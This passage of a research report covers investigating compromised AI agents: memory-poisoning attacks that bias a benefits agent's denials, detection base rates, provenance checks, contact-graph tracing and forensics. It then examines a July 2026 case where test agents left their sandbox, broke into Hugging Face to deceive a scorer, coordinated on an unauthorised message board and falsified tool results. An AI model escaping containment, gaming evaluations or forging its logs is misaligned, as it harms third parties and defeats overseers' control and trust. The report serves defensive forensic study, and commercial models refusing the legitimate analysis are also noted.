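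With the small model Qwen-2.5 3B, the agent wrongly denied every eligible Region B applicant after that point. The region's wrongful denial rate reached 88.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 91% to 56%, averaged over three runs. Anyone measuring accuracy would have noticed. Accuracy also fell with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, from 100% to 87.5%.

The team then used a rule with five conditions, covering income, household size, dependants, earlier benefits and length of residence. They tested two other models on 80 claims each.

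| Model | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after | Region B wrongful denials before | Region B wrongful denials after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 90.0% | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 0% | 75.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, wrongful denials in Region B, the targeted region, rose by a factor of 3.5 while overall accuracy hardly changed. The percentages fit a sample with only eight eligible applicants from that region. If that is right, GPT-4o-mini wrongly denied two of them before the attack and seven after it, while its other errors fell from four to one. That fall would partly explain the stable accuracy, but it may have been chance, since the team ran each condition only once. Sonnet's result is easier to interpret because all six errors in its 80 decisions were denials of eligible people in the targeted region.

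The conference abstract of *The Containment Gap* calls this corruption invisible to standard monitoring. The experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because it didn't include a monitoring system, and breaking the results down by region would have made the change obvious. But an operator would have to think of doing that and know which decisions were correct. A fixed rule supplied the correct answers in the simulation, but for many real tasks nobody knows them until someone complains.

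Hossain and colleagues also estimate that such an attack could cause 8,900 wrongful denials a month in a system with 50,000 applications. The estimate appears to use the 88.9% from the simple rule. Overall accuracy fell sharply under that rule, so the estimate doesn't show how much harm would go unnoticed.

### How many alarms would be real

Altered agents are probably rare among arrivals, and this makes even a good test hard to use. Suppose that 1,000 agents arrive at a platform and attackers have altered two of them. A behavioural test catches 90% of altered agents and raises a false alarm for 2% of clean ones. All these figures are invented. The share of alarms that are real is

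πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of arrivals that attackers have altered, d is the share of altered agents that the test catches, and f is the share of clean agents that it wrongly flags.

| Altered agents caught | False-alarm rate | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.8 | 20.0 | 8% |
| 100% | 2% | 2.0 | 20.0 | 9% |
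| 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |

With the original test, the platform would investigate about twelve agents for each one that was really altered. If it suspended every agent that set off an alarm, it would interrupt the work of about twenty clean ones. Because nearly all the alarms come from the 998 clean agents, catching every altered agent would barely improve these figures, while reducing false alarms would improve them far more.

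An agent's history could in principle provide that reduction. The platform would run the behavioural test first, then examine the histories of only the agents that failed. If the history check cleared 95% of the false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate would fall from 2% to 0.1%. This assumes that the check also confirmed every real case. If it missed one in ten real cases, about 62% of the remaining alarms would be real.

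More seriously, the two checks may go wrong for the same agents. An agent whose owner has just given it new skills and a new purpose may both behave unusually and have an unusual history. Only measurements on real arrivals could show whether a history check achieves anything like this reduction.

### Checks that a history makes possible

With a history, C can run checks that don't depend on how P behaves. It could start by comparing P's state at departure with its state on arrival. Before the copy leaves, A computes a digest of each file, a short value that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the list so that C can tell who made it. When P arrives, C computes the digests again. It should compare them with A's list file by file, because some files, such as those with host settings, are supposed to change in a move. If a memory file or a skill doesn't match, something altered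 it on the way.

In P's case, every digest would match. P stored the instruction on day 0 and the operator copied P on day 4, so A would have signed a list that included the poisoned file. The comparison could rule out tampering in transit but would not show that P was clean.

To find the planted line, someone would have to compare the departing state with a snapshot from before day 0. The comparison would show the planted line along with every legitimate note P had made since the snapshot. Responders could tell them apart only if the history also recorded where each note came from.

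Given those sources, C or A can look for Zha and Wang's sequence of an untrusted write, a later read and a high-risk action. P had completed this sequence by day 2. With a suitable record, A could have noticed it two days before the operator copied P and a week before C's alarm. C could have found the sequence on day 4, but only if P's history had been copied too.

The record has to keep the source attached to the content when an agent summarises it. Xu and colleagues built a system in which the platform, and not the model, labels each memory with its source and a level of trust. The levels run from unknown and external content, through trusted tools and the user's history, to what the user has confirmed and what the system itself supplies. A summary cannot raise the level:

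auth(q, m) ≤ min auth(oᵢ)

Here q is a claim in the memory m, the oᵢ are the observations that support it, and auth is the level of trust. Before each tool call, the software finds the memories that supplied its details, such as an address or a recipient, and compares their level of trust with the risk of the action. External content is enough to justify reading something, but a purchase or a change of credentials requires the user's recorded confirmation. The instruction to resume the workflow would still count as external, no matter how much it sounded like the user.

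In the tests, this check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed legitimate actions that the user had confirmed. The protection depends on the platform labelling every source and confirmation correctly, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forged or mistaken labels would break it. Filtering by provenance failed when an ordinary summary had already removed the provenance. A platform therefore has to record the source when the agent first stores the content. If A started doing this on day 9, it would be too late for P.

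Xu and colleagues use the labels to block actions, but an operator could also use them to look for altered agents. The sequence of saving outside content, reading it back and taking a high-risk action would be a poor test on its own, because honest agents complete it too. For example, an agent does so when it notes a price from a supplier's website and later reads the note and places an order. Contact with hostile text is also common and may not alter an agent. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that counted 506 attempts to inject instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours.

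If C turned away every agent with this sequence in its history, it would have the false-alarm problem again. Zha and Wang say that their defence, which is built on the sequence, blocked all the attacks they demonstrated and still allowed ordinary work. But work in a test environment is probably less varied than the work of a thousand agents from unknown operators.

### Intrusions that ordinary monitoring catches

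One could argue that C doesn't need any of this, because real intrusions leave many traces and companies already have security monitoring. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, supports this argument. An autonomous agent left more than 17,000 recorded events, and a language model sorting ordinary security data first detected the intrusion.

Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, has matched the stages of the intrusion to detection rules in its products. These include rules for a data-processing program that starts a command shell, a process that collects credentials, and a connection to an unusual address. Elastic advises customers to keep such rules on even for approved agents, which is sensible whether or not an agent has a verifiable history.

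Elastic chose the rules after the intrusion, using public accounts of it, and replayed the events with mock data, so the comparison does not measure how often the rules would detect an attack. Still, the objection holds for many attacks. If the instruction in P's memory was to download malware, C's existing tools might catch the download at once. Some of the AgentWorm payloads would probably leave similar traces.

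Such tools have much less to detect when the altered agent does nothing unusual. P sent Q a task through a normal channel, and Q wrote to a folder it was allowed to use. The simulated welfare agent approved and denied claims, which was its job. Elastic has a rule for unusual processes that modify an AI tool's configuration, which could help against the npm malware, since that changed coding agents' settings from outside. But P's own process wrote the planted line, just as it writes P's legitimate notes.

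Matsuoka notes that a filter can stop a harmful command but leave the agent compromised, as a carrier without symptoms that could do harm later if it received wider permissions. If C's monitoring blocks a command from P, C still has to check P's stored state for the instruction that prompted it, and C needs P's history to learn where that instruction came from.

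## Tracing the compromise back to its entry and forward to the agents it reached

C's alarm on day 9 concerns a single agent. Responders now have to find the document that P read on day 0, and then every agent that the instruction has reached since. They search the same records for both, first back in time from the alarm and then forward from the document.

### Two searches on one graph

Investigators of ordinary computer intrusions already work this way, using a graph whose nodes are processes, files, network connections and users, and whose edges show that one affected another. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how they follow the graph backward from the point of detection to the root cause, and forward to the later effects. According to the paper, the method is still hard to apply at scale, so organisations mostly reserve it for serious incidents.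 In a graph for AI agents, the nodes would be agents, documents, memory files and shared folders, and the edges would be reads, writes and handoffs, each with a direction and a time.

The backward search starts from P on C and lists everything that fed into it before the alarm. It repeats this for each item on the list, counting only events earlier than the edge it has just followed. In the invented incident, it goes from P on C to the memory that an operator copied from A on day 4, then to P's write on day 0, and then to the document. It also finds anything else P had read before that write, since the graph alone doesn't show which document was poisoned. Unless the planted line's provenance was recorded, someone has to compare the line with each document.

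The forward search starts from the document and gives each node v the earliest time τ(v) at which the instruction could have arrived there:

τ(v) = min { t : some node u passed content to v at time t, with t ≥ τ(u) }

The condition t ≥ τ(u) restricts the search to paths whose contacts occur in chronological order. Cincera Brack, Sterchi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about epidemics in *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks*. If Ann meets Ben and Ben later meets Carol, an infection can travel from Ann to Carol but not from Carol to Ann. An agent that received a task from P the day before P read the document is therefore not a suspect, and neither is one that last opened the shared folder on day 5.

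In the invented incident, the forward search reaches P on A on day 0, Q on day 2, P on C on day 4, and the three readers of the folder on day 6. That makes six suspects. Without a history, responders can't rule out any of the sixty agents.

| Records available | Agents under suspicion |
|---|---|
| Full history | 6: both copies of P, Q and three readers |
| All except the reads of the shared folder | 15: both copies of P, Q and all 12 agents with access |
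| All except the move from A to C | The search finds 1, but up to 46 could be involved |
| None | 60 |

### When only the record of the move is missing

Suppose that A and B have complete logs of everything else, but nobody recorded that P's state went from A to C. The backward search from the alarm reaches P's memory on C and stops at day 4, because no edge leads into it. The forward search finds nothing either, because P on C has not passed the instruction on. The investigation therefore finds one compromised agent and no cause. The logs on A and B still show how the instruction reached the other five agents, but neither operator has had an alarm that would give them a reason to look, so those five go undetected.

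A careful responder would realise that the memory must have come from somewhere. If C's log is otherwise complete, the responder can rule out the other fourteen agents there, because they received nothing from P or from the other platforms. But the memory could have come from any of the 45 agents on A and B, and that agent could have passed the instruction to any of the rest. Including P on C, there are 46 suspects.

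Other clues may link the two copies of P. Both copies carry the same identifier, so C could ask A whether it has an agent of that name. If A still has a snapshot from day 4 and its memory file matches the one that arrived on C, the two operators can be almost certain of the link, and the search works again. This depends on A having kept the snapshot and being willing to answer, and on the operator not having renamed the copy.

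How much of the trace is lost depends on which record is missing. Without the record of the handoff from P to Q, the search from C would still find the document and both copies of P, but it would miss all four agents on B.

### Guessing the source from the infected agents alone

Responders might have no record of handoffs but still be able to read every agent's memory. They would then know which six agents hold the instruction, and perhaps which agents usually work together. Mathematicians have studied whether this kind of information is enough to find the source of a rumour.

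Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, assume that a rumour starts at one node. Each node that has heard it tells each neighbour after a random delay, all delays follow the same exponential distribution, and nobody forgets the rumour. The investigator knows who has heard it but not when. On a regular tree, a network without loops in which every node has the same number of neighbours, every possible order of spread is then equally likely. The best guess is therefore the node from which the largest number of orders could have started. For N infected nodes, the number of orders starting from v is

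R(v) = N! / ∏ T(u, v)

The product runs over all infected nodes u. T(u, v) is the number of infected nodes in the branch that begins at u, including u, when v is the root of the tree.

The formula gives the wrong answer for the six agents. P on A is linked to its copy, P on C, and to Q, which is linked to the three readers. With P on A as the root, the branches contain 6, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 agents, so R = 720/24 = 30. With Q as the root, they contain 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so R = 720/12 = 60. Each reader scores 12 and P on C scores 6. Under the model's assumptions, Q would have a 45% chance of being the source and P on A only 23%.

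Dates help a great deal here, even without the direction of each contact. They rule out P on C as the source, because the instruction could then have reached P on A only on day 4, after P on A's only contact with Q. They also rule out the three readers, whose contact with Q came four days after Q's contact with P. This leaves P on A and Q. Cincera Brack and colleagues use this kind of case to show the limits of such methods. If we know only that two people have met and both are ill, we can't tell who fell ill first. A record showing that P sent the task and Q received it would settle the matter.

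In a second paper, Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, calculated how often the best guess is right once the rumour has spread very far. On a regular tree where every node has d neighbours, with d at least 3, the chance is

α(d) = d · I(1/(d−2), (d−1)/(d−2)) − (d − 1)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at one half. The table combines results from both papers.

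| Network | Chance of naming the exact source |
|---|---|
| Line | Tends to 0, in proportion to 1/√t after time t |
| Regular tree, 3 neighbours per node | 0.25 |
| Regular tree, number of neighbours growing without limit | 1 − ln 2, about 0.307 |
| Tree that grows polynomially and fairly evenly around the source | Tends to 1 |
| Simulated small-world network, 400 of 5,000 nodes infected | 16% |
| US power grid, simulated rumour, 400 of 4,941 nodes infected | 3% |

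On a line, the best guess at the source is the midpoint of the infected stretch, which is correct only if the rumour has spread equally far in both directions. A regular tree gives more information about the source, but the chance of identifying it cannot exceed one half, because once the rumour has reached a second node, the first two nodes are in identical positions and nothing that happens later can distinguish them.

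Even a 3% success rate is a large improvement on picking one of 400 infected nodes at random, which would be right 0.25% of the time. Wrong guesses also tend to be close to the source. When each node has three neighbours, Shah and Zaman's general formula gives a probability of k/2^(k+1) that the guess is the k-th node infected, so the guess is one of the first four in 81% of cases. Responders could use the ranking to decide which agents to examine first, but not to conclude that they have found the entry point.

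A partial record can improve the odds of finding the source. *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* (2013) assumes that the source is known to be on a list of suspects. On regular trees with more than two neighbours per node, the chance of identifying the source of a large outbreak is then at least one half, however long the list. A log showing only which agents had ever read outside documents would provide such a list.

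Real networks of agents break most of the calculation's assumptions. A shared folder or chat channel shows the same text to many agents at once, so the network has loops and hubs. Many agents read their task files at fixed intervals rather than after exponentially distributed delays, and some models are more likely than others to pass an instruction on. An attacker can also leave the same document where several agents will find it, whereas the calculation assumes a single source. Above all, the calculation requires knowing which agents are infected, so someone has to read sixty memories and recognise the instruction even where an agent has reworded it.

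Newer methods use the times of contacts and return a probability for each candidate. Cincera Brack and colleagues compared seven of them on eight networks and found that belief propagation and a graph neural network performed best overall. Three others gave overconfident probabilities because they treat the states of different nodes as independent. A responder using one of these three could rule out the true source because the method gave it far too low a probability.

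### What one agent's files contain

For an agent like OpenClaw, investigators often have much more than a list of infected agents. Gruber and Hilgert sort what they found in its files into five kinds of artifact. The last column applies them to P on A, assuming it runs on OpenClaw.

| Kind of artifact | What it includes | Possible use in tracing P |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Traces of the model's reasoning, as far as the provider returns them | May suggest why P saved the line |
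| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona, skills, credentials, older copies of the configuration | Shows what P could do and whether its settings changed |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files, the user's profile, the search index | Holds the planted line |
| Communication | Channels, messages, attached files | Shows who sent P what, and what P's user could see |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls, scheduled jobs, delegated tasks | Shows the write on day 0 and the handoff on day 2 |

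The session transcripts are the most useful source. Each entry has its own identifier and that of the entry it follows, and each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so investigators can trace a suspicious action back to the user's message, memory entry or scheduled job that led to it. On A, they could find the call that wrote the planted line and, before it, the tool result that contained the document. They could also rebuild earlier versions of a memory file from the edits recorded in the transcript.

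A transcript records only what passes through the agent's own tools. Gruber and Hilgert note that it misses changes a person makes to the files directly. An operator who copies an agent's directory to another server also bypasses those tools, so OpenClaw would not record the move from A to C.

OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the same directory as its memory, so if the operator copied the whole directory, C may find the events of day 0 on its own disk. C can't fully trust these transcripts, because a compromised agent with access to the files could have changed them. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in the runtime log but not in the transcript, which may indicate tampering. But OpenClaw writes that log to a separate temporary directory, which the operator probably wouldn't have copied.

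When an OpenClaw agent starts a subagent, the parent agent's request appears in the subagent's transcript under the role "user". An investigator who reads only that transcript could conclude that a person gave the order. The parent's session index and tool calls show that the request came from the parent agent. The subagent's transcript often stays on disk even after OpenClaw has removed its index entry.

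Even complete files don't fully explain an agent's choices. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the same inputs can lead to different actions. Gruber and Hilgert therefore treat the link between a cause and an action as an interpretation of the evidence, separate from the record of what the agent did.

### Matching records that share no identifier

Two records may describe the same event without sharing anything that proves it. For example, an agent's harness records that the agent asked for a command, and the operating system records that a process started. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, built a tool that can match such entries by time, program name and command line. It links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, because Wong and Chen consider it worse to blame the wrong agent than to leave the question open.

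Tests on Linux confirmed that the tool did not choose between several visible candidates. They also showed that if two processes fit but the evidence for one is missing, the other looks like a unique match, and the tool may link the command to the wrong process. Such gaps are likely with the version that runs on several operating systems, because it takes samples at intervals and can miss what happens in between. That version also slowed the test programs, with median increases in running time of 62% to 409% across three workloads.

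Wong and Chen meant these tests to show the limits of the matching, not to measure its accuracy, so the results don't provide a success rate that responders could rely on. Each test also ran on a single machine. Matching across platforms would be harder because clocks differ and operators may log different things.

The same mistake could easily happen between A and B. Suppose B received two similar tasks on day 2, one from P for Q and one from a different sender for another agent. If B kept both entries but neither named the sender, a cautious investigator would suspect both recipients. If B had lost Q's entry, the other agent would look like the only match, and the investigator would clear Q and suspend an innocent agent. With an identifier that travels with the task, the investigator would not have to guess.

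### What investigators can get from other platforms

C can examine its own disks, but it depends on A and B for everything else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box investigators have the model's weights and training data. Grey-box investigators have logs, prompts, stored documents and tool calls, but can't see inside the model. Black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs, and need the provider's cooperation for anything more. There is no standard procedure for providers to disclose such evidence.

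C has grey-box access to its own copy of P and black-box access to A and B. It could send test messages to P on A and study the answers, but A might have updated the model or edited the memory in the meantime without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign low confidence to conclusions from such tests. They illustrate the three levels of access with a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs and stored documents, the model's provider can look for poisoned training data, and an outside regulator has to infer the cause from the harmful output.

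White-box access gives the most complete evidence in their scheme, but it would help little with P because the attacker did not change the model's weights. A's record of P's tool calls on day 0 would be far more useful to C.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise investigators to start with the evidence that disappears soonest. For an agent, this includes the text assembled for the model at each step. The text from day 0 is probably gone, but C can still save the current state of its own copy before shutting it down.

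### When the trail leads everywhere

The forward search found only six agents because the invented incident contains no other handoffs. A real purchasing agent would also have sent orders, questions and reports to many others after day 0. Most of these messages would not have contained the instruction, but a search that follows every handoff would still list each recipient and everyone who later heard from them. If each suspect passed something to one new agent a day, the list would double daily and include all sixty agents by day 6, so the full history would be no better than none.

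Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) explain in *HANSARD* why this problem, known in ordinary forensics as dependency explosion, is worse with agents. Any part of a model's input could influence anything the agent does later, and the operating system can't detect which part did.

Sardianos and colleagues have designed HANSARD, a system for recording and investigating systems of several agents, but have not yet built it. To keep the graph manageable, HANSARD would divide each model's input into pieces by source and discard unlikely links between those pieces and the agent's actions in stages. Software would first compare the wording and meaning of each piece with what the agent did. Investigators with access to the model's internals could also measure which pieces affected the output. They would then test the remaining links by removing a piece and running the agent again. Sardianos and colleagues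 accept only this last test as evidence that a piece influenced an action.

The first stage saves the most work but could discard a real link if agents had reworded the instruction, as they did in the *Mind Viruses* tests. Responders therefore have to choose between a long list that contains many clean agents and a short one that may leave out a compromised agent. They could reasonably examine the short list first and keep the long one until they know how much the instruction changed as it passed between agents.

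### When several agents could have done the same harm

Finding the agents that an instruction reached does not establish which of them caused the damage. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent. Suppose the instruction told agents to place a fraudulent order unless another agent had already done so. One of the three readers on B places it. If investigators replay the events without that agent, another reader places the order instead. The order still goes through whichever reader they remove, so none of the three appears to have made a difference.

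Sardianos and colleagues call it attribution laundering when someone deliberately spreads an act over interchangeable agents to get this result. It can also happen by accident, since operators often run several similar agents in case one fails. HANSARD measures an agent's effect as

v(X) = Pr(harm) − Pr(harm without X)

with both probabilities taken from replays. It then compares the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of their separate effects:

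ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(a)) / v(all)

Removing all three readers prevents the order, so v(all) = 1, but removing any one of them alone does not, so each v(a) is 0. This gives ρ = 1 and shows that the harm depended on the group. In a chain of three agents where each step is necessary, every v(a) is 1 and ρ = −2.

The invented incident combines the two patterns, and Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how ρ behaves in such cases. Here ρ would be misleading. Removing either P on A or Q also prevents the order, so each of them has an effect of 1. For all five agents on this route, ρ is (1 − 2)/1 = −1, which does not show that the readers are interchangeable. To see that, investigators would have to calculate ρ for the readers alone, which would require already suspecting them.

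In HANSARD, investigators can also identify the reader that acted by replaying the events while holding the other two readers to what they actually did, which was nothing. If removing the reader that placed the order then results in no order, that reader counts as a cause. The report records that investigators had to hold two other agents fixed to show this. Failing to find a cause this way does not clear an agent, because the search covers only a limited number of combinations.

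All of this requires replays that resemble the original events. Investigators need the model version, its settings and every tool response, and they have to run each replay many times because the agents' behaviour varies. If the model runs on a provider's service and has changed since the incident, a valid replay may be impossible.

Responders can clean up before settling any of this, because all three readers have the instruction, whichever of them placed the order. Attribution becomes necessary when someone wants to claim that a particular event caused the harm or hold a particular organisation responsible, and Sardianos and colleagues set a higher standard of evidence for each. One platform's sealed and complete record supports a description of what happened there. Claiming a cause also requires successful replays, and naming a responsible party requires independent records from separate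 platforms. C could meet the first standard alone if it had prepared such a record before the incident, but it would need records from A or B to meet the last.

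## What investigators could reconstruct after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents crossing from one organisation's systems into another's. Unlike in the invented incident, no attacker had compromised the agents. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Whether the agents had been compromised made little difference at first to the investigators at Hugging Face. Like C on day 9, they saw harmful activity on their own systems, while someone else held the records that would explain it.

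### From the first action to the link with OpenAI

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents at OpenAI start a new message board in a shared store of software packages, where agents had first left messages in May |
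| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered, on a third party's machine |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face had cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about its own research systems |
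| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that their investigations overlap |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. OpenAI didn't know either, and its enquiry of 17 July didn't reveal the connection.

The alert of 19 July concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders found an account at an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It reported that its investigation had also found the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package store. *Now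 we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account of the discovery, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

These matches are much stronger evidence than similar times or program names, because two unrelated investigations would be unlikely to turn up the same credentials, hostname and storage account. But neither company could search the other's records, so the link depended on someone at OpenAI making contact about the credentials. It also depended on the alert, which later activity had triggered. According to OpenAI, that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise its own role.

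### Where the 17,600 actions came from

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had taken over a third party's code sandbox and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox, then matched the commands in them with its own platform logs.

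Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would have had a much shorter history of the intrusion. According to the daily figures in noze's summary, 4,914 of the recovered actions, or 28%, date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's own logs probably recorded few of these actions. A backward search using those logs alone would have stopped at the sandbox, as the search from C stopped at P's memory when nobody had recorded the move from A.

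The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered its logs. Investigators can compare these logs with Hugging Face's own to check commands that reached its systems. This comparison cannot confirm commands that never reached those systems, or reveal actions missing from both sets of logs.

The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent, so investigators could not simply read the logs. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused because the material looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company deciphered most, but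 not all, of the payloads.

The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that the agents sent every destructive command to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the effect. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording on the length of the intrusion. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. Investigators who confused the two periods would search the wrong range of logs.

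### Where the accounts disagree

Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed some of the same events from different records, and their accounts sometimes disagree. Hugging Face dates the first administrator-level command on the third party's sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first confirmed administrator access there to 11:34, more than seven hours later. Neither company explains the difference. OpenAI may have required stronger evidence before it called the access confirmed, or its records may lack the earlier commands. One of OpenAI's own entries supports the earlier time, because it shows that at 03:32 an agent had already shared instructions for taking over that sandbox. A gap of a few hours matters little here, but in the invented incident, whether a copy of P is clean depends on the order of two events.

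Investigators may also have to show that something did not happen, which is a different problem. Some of Hugging Face's evidence for this is good. noze reports that network traffic records rule out bulk extraction from an internal database, and that published software packages still match their expected digests. It also says that a review found no unauthorised changes or branches in the company's source code. But OpenAI describes agents modifying a private code repository there and proposing a change, in a branch that was later deleted without any of it entering the product. The review may have covered only what was left in the repositories afterwards. If so, it could show that the remaining code had no unauthorised changes, but not that the agents had never modified it.

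Some evidence came from outside both companies. The agents had used public repositories on Hugging Face to store tools and stolen data, and the security firm HiddenLayer had found two of these repositories through its monitoring during the incident. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) catalogues 544 objects, of which the firm retrieved 510. Their upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign. HiddenLayer could partly reconstruct the operation command by command within this period, but it could not read many of the encrypted files. The data do not show how the agents first got into Hugging Face, so anyone who had only this collection might have looked for the entry point in the wrong place.

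### What the transcripts added

OpenAI had records that Hugging Face and HiddenLayer lacked, including the messages the agents had left for one another and transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine these records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the board served much the same purpose as the shared folder on B.

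The researchers could trace influence both backward and forward. They identified the agent that had started the board on 8 July and the one that had first posted working Hugging Face credentials, on 10 July. They also followed the work that one coordinating agent had assigned to others, which often passed it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. This tracing was possible partly because the agents had given themselves names and their messages could include the names of both sender and recipient, although nobody had designed this as an audit record.

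The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so the motive is not entirely settled.

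Working only from the files, HiddenLayer described an actor with great ability, little memory and no coherent strategy. The agents had built the same tool several times and had guessed at file names that they could have looked up. HiddenLayer listed several copies of a model running in parallel as one possible explanation, and the transcripts support it. Much of the apparent forgetfulness was probably agents duplicating each other's work. Responders who assumed there was only one agent might have stopped looking after finding one.

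### How complete the outside investigation was

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of 1.2 million message board entries, many of which were fragments of larger files. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on which dates and questions to cover, and OpenAI could redact confidential information from the report. The researchers took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

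To estimate how much was missing, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and some ended early. Sampling messages this way is useful for measuring completeness without a perfect record, but it works only for activity that left a message on the board. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so if some agents had attacked Hugging Face without using the board, both the search and the sample could have missed them.

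The transcripts showed the order of each agent's actions but not when they happened. OpenAI told the researchers it couldn't reconstruct the times within the limits it had, so on their second visit the researchers developed a way to estimate them. Their hour-by-hour account of the attack is therefore approximate.

More worryingly, agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the evaluation's scorer, and the researchers found no sign that they were also trying to mislead human investigators. The researchers cannot rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

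This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have meant other runs, or different logs from those it gave the researchers. Either way, the transcripts investigators relied on contained results that the agents had been able to change. A signature added afterwards would have preserved the false results along with the true ones, as happened when Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a dishonest harness.

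The researchers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse it with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors that they did not notice for some time, and the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific sign of this. They think they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Their counts of agents and messages are probably roughly right, but statements about what the agents intended deserve more caution.

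### A wider search

OpenAI's August report names few outside parties besides Hugging Face. The main ones are the owner of the storage account and a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose application the agents had used as their base. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was later searching about 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity by its agents and expected this to take months. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among them. Not all of these organisations were victims of the July attack. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face intrusion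 the most serious incident it has found.

The number of known incidents is in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state claims that the company had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over its agents but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these allegations, and the larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks.

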